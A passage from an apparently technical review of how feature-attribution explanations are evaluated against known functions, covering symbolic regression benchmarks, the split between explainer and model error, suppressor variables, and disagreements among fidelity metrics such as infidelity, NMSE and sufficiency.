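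The preprint gives these medians for the local explanations from integrated gradients (IG), partial effects (PE) and SHAP. An asterisk marks errors that Aldeia and de França did not normalise.

| Function and model | Cosine: IG | PE | SHAP | Error: IG | PE | SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Korns-11, ITEA | 1.00 | −0.07 | −0.48 | 50.28 | 9.00 × 10¹⁴ | 1.64 |
| Korns-11, Operon | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.07 | 1.25 | 1.25 | 1.33 |
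| Korns-12, ITEA | 1.00 | 0.00 | −0.34 | 1.34 × 10⁷ | 5.61 × 10¹⁷ | 3.87 |
| Korns-12, Operon | 1.00 | 0.00 | −0.07 | 126.71 | 3.20 | 2.99 |
| Vladislavleva-4, ITEA | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.91 | 0.51* | 0.45* | 0.14* |
| Vladislavleva-4, Operon | 1.00 | 0.27 | 0.93 | 0.03* | 0.00* | 0.01* |
| Pagie-1, ITEA | 1.00 | 1.00 | −0.61 | 0.47* | 0.00* | 0.24* |
| Pagie-1, Operon | 1.00 | 0.85 | 1.00 | 0.98* | 0.00* | 0.06* |

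#### How an error reaches 9 × 10¹⁴

The true gradient of Korns-11 is (C, 0, 0, 0, 0), where C is the slope for x and is usually around 10,000. Aldeia and de França print an ITEA formula whose explanation error is close to the median. It is a sum of nine cosines and a constant, and it uses all four dummy features. One term is

−0.089·cos(z⁴v³w⁴ / (x²y²))

The term never changes the prediction by more than 0.089, but its slope can be very large. At x = y = −10 and z = v = w = −40, the slope for the dummy feature z can reach 0.089 × 4 × 40¹⁰/10⁴, or 3.7 × 10¹¹. The true slope for x at that point is at most about 24,000, so the spread of the true scores is at most 4.6 × 10⁸. Squaring the slope for z and dividing by this spread gives a normalised error of 3 × 10¹⁴ from z alone.

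Operon's partial effects for Korns-11 score far better, with an error of 1.25, because they are close to zero. Aldeia and de França credit Operon with selecting the important features more competently, and the formula they print does contain only one dummy variable. But that formula is almost flat except where x or z is close to zero, so its gradient is negligible beside C. An explanation of all zeros has a squared distance of C² from the reference, and the spread of the reference is 0.8C², which gives an error of exactly 1.25.

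For the two Korns functions, no explanation has a lower error than an explanation of all zeros would. The Korns-12 reference has only two non-zero scores, so an all-zero explanation would have an error of at most 1.67 on that function. The lowest error in the table is 2.99.

#### A perfect cosine with an error of 13 million

On Korns-12, integrated gradients of ITEA's models have a cosine similarity of 1.00 and a normalised error of 1.34 × 10⁷. If both numbers described a single explanation, it would point in the right direction but be about 3,000 times too long, which is mathematically possible because cosine similarity ignores length.

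That account is unlikely, because exact integrated gradients add up to the change in the prediction, which is small for most of these models. The huge error more plausibly comes from numerical problems, as with the step functions. If ITEA's formulas for Korns-12 contain steep terms in the dummy features, as those for Korns-11 do, a few sampled slopes can dominate the sum. Large dummy scores would also lower the cosine, but only slightly if they are rare, because the published values are medians of averages over many test points. If one point in a hundred had a huge error and a cosine near 0, the average cosine would be about 0.99 at best, so numerical error does not fully explain the published 1.00.

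ITEA's cosines for integrated gradients are weak evidence that the method found the right direction. All four are 1.00, even on Korns-11, where partial effects scored −0.07 and SHAP −0.48. Nearly perfect cosines are hard to believe for a model that fits no better than a constant, and the preprint describes the signs on Korns-12 as only "partially correlated" with the truth.

#### Accurate predictions, wrong explanations

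Pagie-1 was the only one of the four functions that the models fitted well, with prediction errors close to zero. Even on this function, cosine similarity was −0.61 for SHAP on ITEA's models and 0.85 for partial effects on Operon's. Aldeia and de França comment that a model can be accurate on the test data without behaving like the true function.

The way they generated the data may explain how. Each feature takes about 1,000 values, from −5 to 5 in steps of 0.01. A full grid of both features would have about a million rows, but they reduced the data to 1,000 rows to match the physics datasets. If both columns contain the same 1,000 values in the same order, x equals y in every row. The model 2/(1 + x⁻⁴) would then predict perfectly while ignoring y, and its gradient would have a cosine similarity of only 0.71 with the true one. SHAP also evaluates the model at inputs where x and y differ,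 and such data would contain no examples of those.

This would also explain the asterisks on Pagie-1, because the true gradient gives both features the same score whenever x = y. It would not explain the asterisks on Vladislavleva-4, whose features take independent random values.

Vladislavleva-4 is mainly a test of extrapolation. Training values run from 0.05 to 6 and test values from −0.5 to 10, so only about 6% of test points would have all five features inside the training range. The true slopes are small far from the centre, about 0.002 when every feature is 10, so Operon's error of 0.00 for partial effects is weak evidence of accuracy. Its cosine of 0.27 shows that the direction was mostly wrong.

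### Does explanation quality follow model quality?

Aldeia and de França conclude that explanation quality correlates with model quality, and advise analysts to check a model's accuracy before trusting explanations of it. The results broadly support this. Symbolic regression produced the most accurate models and the explanations closest to the reference, the linear models did badly on both accuracy and explanation quality, and for the Korns functions both the predictions and the explanations were useless.

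They do not report a correlation coefficient, however, and accuracy is not the only difference between the models. Operon and ITEA produce smooth formulas from much the same functions and operations as the physics equations. Aldeia and de França attribute the poorer explanations of random forests and XGBoost to the way trees divide the inputs into regions. Comparing well-fitted and badly fitted models of the same kind would separate the effect of accuracy from that of the model's form.

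The harder functions also include exceptions. On Vladislavleva-4, Operon's mean absolute error was 0.19 and ITEA's was 1.41, but ITEA's partial effects had the better cosine, 0.87 against 0.27. ITEA also had the lower normalised prediction error, 1.18 against 2.97, so which model is better depends on the measure. Distrusting explanations of inaccurate models is sound advice, but high accuracy on test data does not guarantee a correct explanation, as Pagie-1 shows.

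### Later work

Aldeia and de França planned to add equations from outside physics, include more symbolic regression methods, and study how the number of features affects explanations. Aldeia's doctoral thesis, *Current Challenges of Symbolic Regression* (2025), instead deals with how to optimise, select, simplify and benchmark formulas. Cavalab's *SRBench*, a benchmark that Aldeia and de França helped to update in 2025, covers 25 symbolic regression methods, compared with two in their earlier study. The thesis compares these methods on prediction error, formula size and the computation required, but not on the quality of explanations.

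Other researchers have since built related tests. The framework by Miró-Nicolau and colleagues covers classifiers, whereas *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) stays with regression. It explains a model that forecasts the Lorenz-63 system, three equations that describe simplified convection, and compares the explanations with references derived from the physics. Gradient-based explanations could be matched to these references. Aggregating explanations discarded information that matters in regression.

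## When an explanation differs from the true one, is the explainer or the model at fault?

An explanation of a fitted model can differ from the true explanation because the explainer misdescribes the model, or because the model differs from the generating function. *The Blame Problem in Evaluating Local Explanations and How to Tackle It* (Akhavan Rahnama, 2023) calls the difficulty of telling these cases apart the blame problem. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) points out that looking at the explanation doesn't solve it.

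An evaluator who knows the generating function can measure the two errors separately, provided that everyone agrees on what a correct explanation is.

### Splitting the gap in two

Let t(f) be the exact explanation of the generating function and t(f̂) the exact explanation of the fitted model, both of the same type, such as gradients. The explainer's output on the fitted model is ψ(f̂). Its distance from the truth about f has two parts:

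ψ(f̂) − t(f) = [ψ(f̂) − t(f̂)] + [t(f̂) − t(f)]

The first bracket is the explainer error and the second is the model error.

In the running example, f = x₁·x₂ and the exact gradient at (2, 3, 1) is (3, 2, 0). The faulty model f̂ = x₁·x₂ + 0.1·x₃ has the gradient (3, 2, 0.1). If an explainer returns (3.1, 1.9, 0.1) for this model, the explainer error is (0.1, −0.1, 0) and the model error is (0, 0, 0.1).

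The two errors can also cancel out. An explainer that rounds small scores down to zero would return (3, 2, 0) for the faulty model. This matches the true gradient of the force, so cosine similarity is 1 and normalised error is 0. But the explanation is wrong about the model because it omits the model's use of the dummy feature.

Heiß, Bögel and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Error Sources in Global Feature Effect Estimation*, derive a more detailed split for partial dependence, the average prediction when one feature is held at a chosen value. They retrain the model and redraw the data many times to divide each error into a bias, which persists across repetitions, and a variance, which changes between them. In their simulations, computing the explanation on the training data instead of separate data added negligible bias, and sample size mattered more.

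### Which comparison isolates which error

| Comparison | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Explainer's output on f with the exact explanation of f | Explainer error on f |
| Explainer's output on f̂ with the exact explanation of f̂ | Explainer error on f̂ |
| Exact explanation of f̂ with the exact explanation of f | Model error |
| Explainer's output on f̂ with its output on f | Model error, plus any difference between the explainer's errors on the two functions |

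Carmichael and Scheirer made the comparison in the top row by running explainers directly on 2,000 known formulas. Every explainer made errors, which could not have come from a fitted model because there was none. However, an explainer's error on the true function f may differ from its error on the fitted model f̂. For example, integrated gradients are easy to compute accurately for x₁·x₂, but erratic for a decision tree trained to approximate it.

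Akhavan Rahnama therefore prefers to test explainers on models simple enough that exact explanations can be derived from the models themselves. In logistic regression, for example, the log-odds of a class are a sum of weights times feature values, so each product is a feature's exact contribution. However, an explainer that succeeds on such a model may still fail on a neural network. Carmichael and Scheirer conclude more modestly that an explainer that fails on simple models should not be expected to do well on complicated ones.

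A reference explanation derived only from the data cannot separate the explainer's errors from the model's. Akhavan Rahnama gives an example from the OpenXAI benchmark, where the reference for one cluster of points gives no importance to the horizontal feature. The trained network's nearest decision boundary does depend on that feature, so an explainer that correctly reported this would receive a lower score. *Be Careful When Evaluating Explanations Regarding Ground Truth* (2023) cites experiments in which neural networks did not necessarily use the important features that researchers had built into synthetic data.

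Model error is easiest to isolate when the true function and the model both have formulas. Aldeia and de França differentiate the symbolic regression models exactly, so their local results for partial effects contain practically no explainer error. The normalised error of 9 × 10¹⁴ on Korns-11 therefore came from the model.

### What a same-explainer reference leaves out

For other explainers, the physics benchmark makes the comparison in the bottom row of the table. This comparison does not measure any error that the explainer makes equally on f and f̂.

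An explainer that ignores the model and always returns (3, 2, 0) is the extreme case. It gives the same output on f̂ as on f, so comparing the two gives a cosine similarity of 1 and a normalised error of 0 for every model. Its stability is also a perfect 0. Against the true gradients at the three test points used earlier, (2, 3, 1), (3, 3, 1) and (5, 1, 1), it would average a cosine similarity of only 0.90 and a normalised error of 0.37.

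Of the four metrics, only infidelity reveals that this explainer is at fault. If the fitted model is exactly x₁·x₂ and the perturbations are independent with σ = 0.1, the explainer's average infidelity over the three points is 0.0468, compared with 0.0001 for the gradient. Testing only at (2, 3, 1) would miss the fault, because (3, 2, 0) happens to be the correct explanation there.

*XAI-TRIS* compared 16 popular explainers with four baselines that do not use the model, including two edge-detection filters. The explainers often did not do significantly better than these baselines at finding the pixels that determined the class. An edge filter would get a perfect score against a same-explainer reference, because it returns the same map for any model.

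A partial version of the same fault also raises the cosine. At (5, 1, 1), the true gradient is (1, 5, 0) and the linear model f̂ = 3x₁ + 2x₂ − 6 has gradient (3, 2, 0), so their cosine similarity is 0.71. If the explainer wrongly adds 10 to every score, it returns (11, 15, 10) for f and (13, 12, 10) for f̂, and the cosine similarity rises to 0.99. Normalised error stays at 0.93, because the added 10 cancels out of both the differences and the spread. It would be about 21 if the explainer's scores for f̂ were compared with the true gradient instead.

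Akhavan Rahnama argues that tests that perturb the input can also count a classifier's fault against the explainer. If LIME highlights a bird's body and the classifier still predicts "bird" after the body is removed, the test counts against LIME, though the classifier may be at fault. This objection is weaker for infidelity on f̂, because the explanation is supposed to describe the classifier. If the classifier doesn't need the body, saying that it does is an error. The objection is stronger when the altered image is so unnatural that the classifier's prediction reveals little about how it classifies ordinary images.

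#### Random explainers lose marks even on a perfect model

LIME's random sampling gives it an imperfect result even when f̂ equals f. Suppose each attribution score has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 0.1. At (2, 3, 1), the normalised error between two runs averages about 0.013, twice the 0.006 average between a single run and the exact gradient.

Using the same random samples for both functions would remove this penalty but would also hide the sampling error. Another option is to run LIME twice on f and report the difference as the lowest error any model could be expected to reach.

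#### The case for the design

Aldeia and de França chose a same-explainer reference because scores from different explainers, such as SHAP and partial effects, mean different things. A single reference for all explainers would be unfair to some of them. They also warn that a wrong explanation may be due to the model, the explainer, or a lack of data near the point.

This design works well for comparing models. When SHAP is used to explain two models and the true equation, the model whose explanations are closer to the equation's probably preserves more of what SHAP measures. The design works poorly for ranking explainers, because an explainer can improve its score by responding less to the model. Ranking them requires an exact reference of each explainer's own type: true gradients for partial effects, and exact Shapley values with the same baseline for SHAP.

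### Accurate models with the wrong explanation

A highly accurate model can still be at fault. A small ripple in a model's output can change its slopes a great deal, and the accurate models of Pagie-1 had explanations that differed from the true ones. A model can also rely on a feature correlated with the true cause instead of the cause itself.

Suppose x₃ is now a second scale's reading instead of a dummy, and always agrees with the mass x₁. The model f̂ = x₂·x₃ then predicts the force perfectly. At (2, 3, 2) its gradient is (0, 2, 3), while the true formula's gradient is (3, 2, 0). The cosine similarity is 0.31 and the normalised error is 3.86, entirely because of model error. Testing on more data in which the readings agree would never reveal this error. An experimenter who knows f can find it by querying both functions where the readings differ. At (2, 3, 5), for example, the true force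 is 6 newtons but the model predicts 15.

Any weighted average of x₁·x₂ and x₂·x₃ fits the data equally well, so the slope for x₁ could be anything from 0 to 3. Borgonovo and colleagues describe how Fisher and colleagues address this problem by considering a feature's importance across all models that predict almost as well as the best one. Here that would give a range of slopes instead of a single misleading number.

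Mistaking a stand-in for a cause can be dangerous in medicine. Aldeia and de França cite a model that predicted a lower risk of death from pneumonia for patients with asthma. Researchers traced the pattern to the medicine these patients were taking. An explanation that attributes the lower predicted risk to asthma is correct about the model, but a doctor who took it as a fact about asthma might withhold the treatment that was lowering the patients' risk.

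### Suppressor variables: a dispute with no error to blame

In the cases so far, either the model differed from the true function or the explainer misdescribed the model. Suppressor variables, which have no association with the target but help a model remove noise from another feature, make the explanation differ from the true one even when neither has happened.

Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, start from a simple case. The target z is either 1 or −1, and the inputs are

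x₁ = z + n and x₂ = n

where n is noise. The best model is x₁ − x₂, which equals z exactly. If the noise is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, the best guess from x₁ alone is right 84% of the time. A guess from x₂ alone is right 50% of the time, no better than chance, yet adding x₂ to x₁ raises accuracy to 100%.

The gradient of the best model is (1, −1), so it gives the two features equal weight. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) objects that this suggests equal contributions, although x₂ carries only the noise. Other explainers can give x₂ even more credit. Suppose z = 1 and n = −1, so the input is (0, −1) and the model's output is 1:

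| Explanation | Score for x₁ | Score for x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 1 | −1 |
| SHAP, treating the features as independent | 0 | 1 |
| SHAP, allowing for their correlation | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Permutation importance (global, rise in squared error) | 4 | 2 |
| Pattern (global) | 1 | 0 |

When SHAP treats the features as independent, x₂ gets all the credit and x₁ gets none, because x₁ is at its average of 0. When SHAP accounts for the correlation, the features share the credit, because here neither value alone provides any information about z, but together they determine it.

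The Pattern method scores each feature by its covariance with the model's output. The output, z, is unrelated to x₂, so x₂ scores zero. Wilming and colleagues analysed a more general version of the problem and found that LIME, integrated gradients and partial dependence also assign importance to the suppressor. The methods that gave it zero all used the correlations in the data. Keeping only the highest-scoring features does not solve the problem, because the suppressor's weight can be more than twice the informative feature's.

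The model x₁ − x₂ is the correct function of the inputs, and (1, −1) is its exact gradient, so neither part of the two-part split contains an error. The disagreement is about what t, the exact explanation, should be. If t is (1, 0), the gradient has a cosine similarity of 0.71 with it. The normalised error is 2, no better than the average from randomly shuffling t's scores.

### Truth about the model or truth about the data

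Wilming and colleagues hold that a feature should count as important only if it is statistically associated with the target. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, defend this requirement by looking at what people want from explanations. A doctor may reject a good model because it seems to rely on something unrelated to the disease. For example, blood pressure may indicate a disease but also rise with age. A model then needs the patient's age to interpret the reading, even if age is not associated with the disease.

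They also question what it means for a model to "use" a feature. In a hiring model, a weight on a protected attribute such as sex does not by itself show whether the model discriminates or is removing the attribute's influence from another feature, so that its output no longer depends on sex.

Miró-Nicolau and colleagues disagree. They distinguish truth about the process that generated the data from truth about the model's behaviour, and their framework tests explanations only against the model's behaviour.

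The earlier example of weighing a liquid shows why both positions are reasonable. The model subtracts the mass of the empty bottle, x₂, from the mass of the full one, x₁. Using a heavier bottle raises both readings equally and leaves the answer unchanged, so in this sense x₂ has no effect and (1, 0) is a reasonable explanation. But if the scale for the empty bottle breaks and reads zero, the answer is too high by the whole mass of the bottle, and an engineer who had seen only (1, 0) would have no warning of this. Measured by infidelity, (1, −1) is the better explanation, scoring 0 against 0.01 for (1, 0) with independent perturbations of σ = 0.1.

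A reference taken from the data can also penalise a model for ignoring information it doesn't need. *XAI-TRIS* acknowledges that a model may use only some of the pixels associated with the class, and that an explanation showing this is equally correct. One of its metrics therefore measures the share of importance that falls on associated pixels, without requiring the explanation to cover all of them.

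#### It depends on the use

*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) compares the two ways of computing SHAP scores and concludes that neither is right in general. One test used a model of loan defaults to measure how much applicants could lower their risk by setting a feature to its average. SHAP did better when it treated features as independent. According to *Epistemic values in feature importance methods* (2021), the researchers inferred that being true to the model is best for most applications. The 2021 paper objects that this separates a model from the setting where people use it, making its effect on real populations harder to assess.

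The loan test is good evidence about how to change a model's prediction but weaker evidence about how to prevent defaults, because a change that improves an applicant's score may not make the applicant more likely to repay. Haufe and colleagues make this distinction for all advice that explainers produce by changing inputs. They also accept that "correct explanation" can mean several things, depending on what the user wants to know.

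#### Association is not enough either

Requiring an association with the target works well for the bottle but fails for some interactions between features. Let x₁ and x₂ each be 1 or −1 with equal probability, independently of each other, and let the target be x₁·x₂. Knowing only one feature leaves the target equally likely to be 1 or −1, so neither feature is associated with the target on its own, but together they determine it. *cc-Shapley* (Martin and Haufe, 2026) uses a product of two binary features to argue that judging features one at a time is insufficient. *XAI-TRIS* avoids the problem by also counting features that are linked to the target by construction.

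Martin and Haufe propose using causal knowledge instead. In their example, a patient eats breakfast before a blood glucose test for diabetes. The reading is

glucose = 85 + 0.4 × carbohydrates + 40 × diabetes + noise

where carbohydrates are in grams and diabetes is 1 or 0. A reading of 125 is typical of a healthy person who ate 100 grams, but also of a diabetic who ate nothing. A good model therefore predicts a lower risk of diabetes after a large breakfast, given the same reading, and ordinary Shapley values give carbohydrates a negative score. A reader could easily conclude that a large breakfast protects against diabetes.

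Their method, cc-Shapley, measures a feature's importance after setting the other features by intervention instead of observing them. Forcing the glucose reading to a particular value cuts its link with both breakfast and diabetes, so breakfast size no longer provides any information about the disease and carbohydrates get a score of zero. The calculation requires knowing which variables cause which. A designer of synthetic data knows this, but Haufe and colleagues note that analysts of real data rarely do.

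## Do the metrics agree, and which errors does each one miss?

The four metrics can disagree even when the model is perfect and the gradient is the agreed reference. The table shows their values for six explanations of x₁·x₂ at (2, 3, 1), with σ = 0.1 for infidelity and stability. The explainers in the top four rows recalculate the gradient at every input, so the doubled version, for example, is always twice the gradient at that input. The two constant explainers give the same attributions at every input. Higher is better for cosine similarity, and lower is better for the other three metrics.

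| Explanation | Infidelity | Stability | Cosine similarity | NMSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact gradient (3, 2, 0) | 0.0001 | 0.02 | 1 | 0 |
| Doubled (6, 4, 0) | 0.1301 | 0.08 | 1 | 2.79 |
| Swapped (2, 3, 0) | 0.0201 | 0.02 | 0.92 | 0.43 |
| Sign reversed (−3, −2, 0) | 0.5201 | 0.02 | −1 | 11.14 |
| Constant (3, 2, 0) | 0.0001 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Constant (1, 1, 1) | 0.0601 | 0 | 0.80 | 1.29 |

Stability misses the most errors. The swapped and reversed gradients score the same as the correct one, and both constants get a perfect 0. Even if the evaluator treats the true gradient's 0.02 as the target instead of 0, only the doubled gradient and the constants look wrong.

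Cosine similarity does not detect the doubling. It also gives overly high scores to the swapped gradient and to the constant (1, 1, 1), which assigns the dummy feature as much importance as the mass. Only the reversed gradient gets a clearly bad score.

Infidelity and NMSE penalise every faulty explanation in the table except the constant (3, 2, 0), but they do not identify the fault. Multiplying every score by 1.39 would give the same infidelity and NMSE as swapping mass and acceleration, and only the cosine would differ. Both metrics are also worse for the doubled gradient than for (1, 1, 1), so an analyst who only wants to know which feature matters more would pick the less informative explanation by using them to choose.

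At (2, 3, 1), the constant attribution (3, 2, 0) ties with or beats the exact gradient on all four metrics, because it happens to be correct there. The only sign of a problem at that point is its stability of 0, compared with 0.02 for the true gradient. At (5, 1, 1), its infidelity, cosine and NMSE are all poor. Agreement among all four metrics at a single point is therefore weak evidence that an explainer works.

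### When infidelity and normalised error part ways

Infidelity and NMSE put the six explanations in the same order. For small independent perturbations, infidelity is approximately σ² times the squared distance from the gradient, and NMSE is the same squared distance divided by the spread of the true scores. At (2, 3, 1) this gives

INFD = 0.0467 × NMSE + 0.0001

so the two metrics rank any set of explanations identically at this point.

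The multiplier depends on the spread, which changes from point to point, so average infidelity and average NMSE can rank explainers differently. Suppose explainer A is exact at (2, 3, 1) but wrong by 0.1 in one of the two non-zero scores at (0.1, 0.1, 1), where the true slopes are tiny. Explainer B is exact at (0.1, 0.1, 1) but wrong by 1 in one score at (2, 3, 1). A has the better average infidelity, 0.00015 against 0.0051, but the worse average NMSE, 0.75 against 0.11.

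Large perturbations can also make the metrics disagree, because the gradient is often not the best predictor of how the output changes when the input moves far, such as to zero. Gaussian perturbations can have a similar effect if the function curves enough. For x₁³ at x₁ = 1, with x₂ as a dummy, the gradient is (3, 0). With σ = 0.1, its infidelity is 0.0027, compared with 0.0909 for the doubled gradient (6, 0). With σ = 1, the doubled gradient has the lower infidelity, 33 compared with 42, because the curve is steeper on average over that wide region than at the point. The NMSE of (6, 0) is 2 for both values of σ.

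When perturbations are correlated, infidelity can miss errors that cancel out. For example, if the perturbations of mass and acceleration have a correlation of 0.9, again with σ = 0.1, the swapped gradient (2, 3, 0) has an infidelity of 0.0023, while (3.5, 2.5, 0), which overstates both slopes by 0.5, has an infidelity of 0.0098. But the swapped gradient's NMSE is four times as high, 0.43 against 0.11.

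Using contributions as the reference reverses the NMSE ranking without any change to the perturbations. If the reference is (3, 3, 0), the contributions from a zero baseline, the exact contributions have an NMSE of 0 and the gradient has an NMSE of 0.17. Infidelity with small perturbations still favours the gradient.

### Three criteria, three winners

Many other metrics also need no reference. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues cite a review that counted more than 400 metrics for explanations. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega prove in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* that infidelity can rank two explanations in the opposite order from sufficiency and comprehensiveness. Both of these criteria depend only on which k features have the highest scores. Sufficiency measures how far the output falls when only those features are kept, so a smaller fall is better.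 Comprehensiveness measures how far it falls when they are removed, so a larger fall is better.

Their example is a model with four features, each of which is present or absent. The output is 20 when all four are present. Removing only x₁, x₂, x₃ or x₄ lowers it by 12, 3, 2 or 1 respectively. Infidelity removes one feature at a time, and k is 2.

| Explanation | Top two features | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
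|---|---|---|---|---|
| (12, 3, 2, 1) | x₁, x₂ | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| (2, 4, 3, 1) | x₂, x₃ | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| (2, 1, 4, 3) | x₃, x₄ | 28 | 14 | 19 |

Each explanation scores best on a different criterion because the features interact. The scores (12, 3, 2, 1) match the single-feature effects exactly, so their infidelity is 0. But the two top-ranked features, x₁ and x₂, produce an output of only 1 without the other two, so this explanation is the worst on sufficiency. Removing x₃ and x₄ together lowers the output by 19, although removing either one alone hardly changes it, so the explanation that ranks them highest scores best on comprehensiveness.

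The running example shows part of the same problem. With a zero baseline and k = 1, an explanation that ranks mass first has the best possible comprehensiveness, because removing mass removes all 6 newtons of force, but the worst possible sufficiency, because mass without acceleration produces no force. An explanation that ranks the dummy first has the same sufficiency, so sufficiency cannot distinguish mass from a feature that has no effect.

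### Does a known truth settle the choice?

Shanklin and colleagues argue that such conflicts are not measurement errors. A faithful explanation must make a true claim about the model, but a vector of scores doesn't specify the claim. The vector (3, 2, 0) could be a forecast of how the output will change, a ranking of the features, or a selection of the two that matter. Infidelity tests the forecast, while sufficiency and comprehensiveness test the selection in different ways.

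To make the choices visible, they describe a criterion by three components: the altered inputs it uses, the model response that counts in the explanation's favour, and the rule for combining the results. For infidelity, these are the distribution of perturbations, the squared error of the forecast, and the average. They rewrote eight published criteria in this form. An evaluator then has to justify each component by how people will use the explanation.

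The case study is the notice a US lender must send when it refuses credit, stating the principal reasons. Researchers at Wells Fargo proposed choosing the reasons with Shapley values. Their method compares the applicant with an approved reference applicant, divides the difference in predicted log-odds of default among several factors, and names the factors with the largest shares.

Suppose a short credit history and heavy use of available credit together raise the log-odds by 4, but neither has any effect without the other. Missed payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5, each independently. The short history and heavy use each get a Shapley value of 2, so a notice with two reasons names missed payments and inquiries. But correcting either the history or the credit use would lower the log-odds by 4, more than correcting either of the named factors. If the lender had the wrong figure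 for credit use, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it.

Ranking factors by the effect of correcting each one alone can also mislead when factors interact. If a penalty applies when either of two factors is bad, and both are, correcting one leaves the penalty in place, so the ranking attributes none of it to either factor. Shanklin and colleagues conclude that the purpose of the notice is a reason to choose a reference applicant close to the approval threshold, but does not determine how to treat interactions.

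A known function removes any doubt about what the model does, but more than one set of attribution scores can still be correct. In the credit example, where every effect is given exactly, the scores (2, 2, 3, 2.5) are correct as a division of the total, and (4, 4, 3, 2.5) are correct as the effects of single corrections. This counts against the view that metrics conflict because evaluators usually lack a known truth. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues do warn that results obtained without one can be partial and misleading, and they compare such evaluation to judging clusters of data without labels.

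*Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of evaluation methods, states that synthetic data can test fidelity only if it encodes exactly one explanatory rationale. The function x₁·x₂ does not meet this condition until the evaluator chooses either its gradient or its contributions as the correct explanation. Sarpong and Commey go further and call the question of which of two conflicting explanations is correct "usually ill-posed", because the answer depends on which axioms the user prefers.

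A known function is enough to reject the worst explanations. For example, (0, 0, 6) gives all the credit to the dummy feature, which is wrong whether the scores are read as a forecast, a ranking or a division of the output. The known function can settle other disputes, such as the one between (3, 2, 0) and (3, 3, 0), only after the evaluator has decided what the scores are supposed to mean.

### Testing the metrics on explanations assumed to be perfect

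If researchers have a perfect explanation, they can test a metric by checking that it gives a perfect score. Miró-Nicolau, Jaume-i-Capó and Moyà-Alcover (2024), in *A comprehensive study on fidelity metrics for XAI*, tried this with decision trees, whose decision steps can be inspected. They trained one tree on 50,000 images of circles, squares and crosses on a black background, and another on similar images with textured backgrounds. Each tree predicts a number that depends on how many shapes of each kind the image contains. For each of 2,000 further images, the explanation was the set of pixels the tree tested to reach its prediction, weighted by impurity, the measure the tree uses to choose its splits.

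The table gives the mean scores for infidelity and three other metrics. Faithfulness correlation compares the summed attribution scores of random groups of pixels with the fall in the model's output when those pixels are replaced. Faithfulness estimate does the same for one region at a time. Region perturbation removes regions in order of importance and averages the fall in output.

| Metric | Score treated as perfect | Black background | Textured background |
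|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness correlation | 1 | 0.79 | 0.30 |
| Faithfulness estimate | 1 | 0.78 | 0.49 |
| Region perturbation | 1 | 0.22 | 0.23 |
| Infidelity | 0 | 5.99 | 8.63 × 10⁷ |

The researchers conclude that the metrics are not reliable enough for real use, and suggest that this is partly because the altered images are unlike the training data. But the test also assumes that a list of the pixels on the tree's path is a perfect explanation in every sense, including as a prediction of how the output changes. Suppose a tree returns 6 newtons if x₁ > 1 and x₂ > 2, and 0 otherwise. At (2, 3, 1) the path explanation might be (0.5, 0.3, 0), which correctly names the features that the tree tested. Setting the mass, x₁, to zero lowers the output by 6, but the infidelity formula treats 0.5 as a rate and predicts a fall of 0.5 × 2 = 1. The squared error is 25, which correctly reflects how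 poorly the scores predict the change.

The published numbers suggest that scale was a large part of the problem. The formula for the labels keeps them between −0.92 and 0.92, and a tree predicts averages of its training labels, so no perturbation can change the output by more than about 1.83. An explanation of all zeros would therefore have an infidelity of at most 3.4, well below the 5.99 that the supposedly perfect explanation received. On textured backgrounds, the mean infidelity of 8.63 × 10⁷ implies that the explanation's forecasts of the output change were wrong by thousands of units. Rescaling the explanation before scoring it would have kept infidelity below 3.4 in both experiments. The exact figures may be unreliable, because the published standard deviation for textured backgrounds, 1.1 × 10¹⁰, is about five times the largest value possible given the published mean and maximum.

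Region perturbation averages drops in the output, so its best value depends on the model and need not be 1. For x₁·x₂ at (2, 3, 1), removing the features in the correct order gives drops of 0, 6, 6 and 6, an average of 4.5.

The two correlation metrics ignore the scale of the scores, so scale cannot explain their drop from nearly 0.8 to 0.30 and 0.49. The drop shows that the background strongly affects them. However, the path shows only which tests the tree applied to the original image, and changing a pixel can send the image down a branch that the explanation does not describe.

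### Testing the metrics without a known explanation

Hedström, Bommer and colleagues (2023), in *The Meta-Evaluation Problem in Explainable AI*, test metrics without using perfect explanations. Their software, MetaQuantus, makes a negligible change to the input or to the model's weights and checks whether a metric's scores stay much the same, then makes a drastic change and checks whether they get worse. It gives each metric an overall rating from 0 to 1. They tested ten metrics on four image data sets, but did not test infidelity. On ImageNet, pixel-flipping, which removes pixels in order of importance, had the highest rating (0.70) and faithfulness correlation the lowest (0.48). Two measures of stability, max-sensitivity and the local Lipschitz ratio, both got about 0.61.

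A result of 1 is hard to reach because one of the four components is the average p-value from a test of whether the negligible change shifted the metric's scores. If the change adds only random noise, the p-values are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and average 0.5, so a well-behaved metric would get at most about 0.88 overall.

The drastic change is also a questionable test of faithfulness. If scrambling the weights turned x₁·x₂ into 5x₃ − x₁, and the evaluator reran the explainer, the new gradient (−1, 0, 5) would have an infidelity of 0. This score is correct because the gradient describes the scrambled model exactly, but MetaQuantus would rate the metric lower because the score did not get worse.

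Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, checked whether metrics give consistent results, using tests that psychologists apply to questionnaires. They tested faithfulness estimate, which they call faithfulness, and a version of region perturbation that removes single pixels, but not infidelity. They applied four explainers and an edge detector to 10,000 small CIFAR-10 photographs, using a network with 86% accuracy. They had no known correct explanations to compare against.

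One of their tests measures whether a metric ranks the explainers the same way on every image. Krippendorff's α is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for random ones, and researchers often treat values below 0.65 as unreliable. The highest value was 0.48, and faithfulness scored between 0.04 and 0.18. The rankings also changed when the researchers replaced pixels with random colours instead of the average colour. Removing the least important pixels first, instead of the most important, reversed the order of the explainers and put the edge detector, which ignores the model, among the best.

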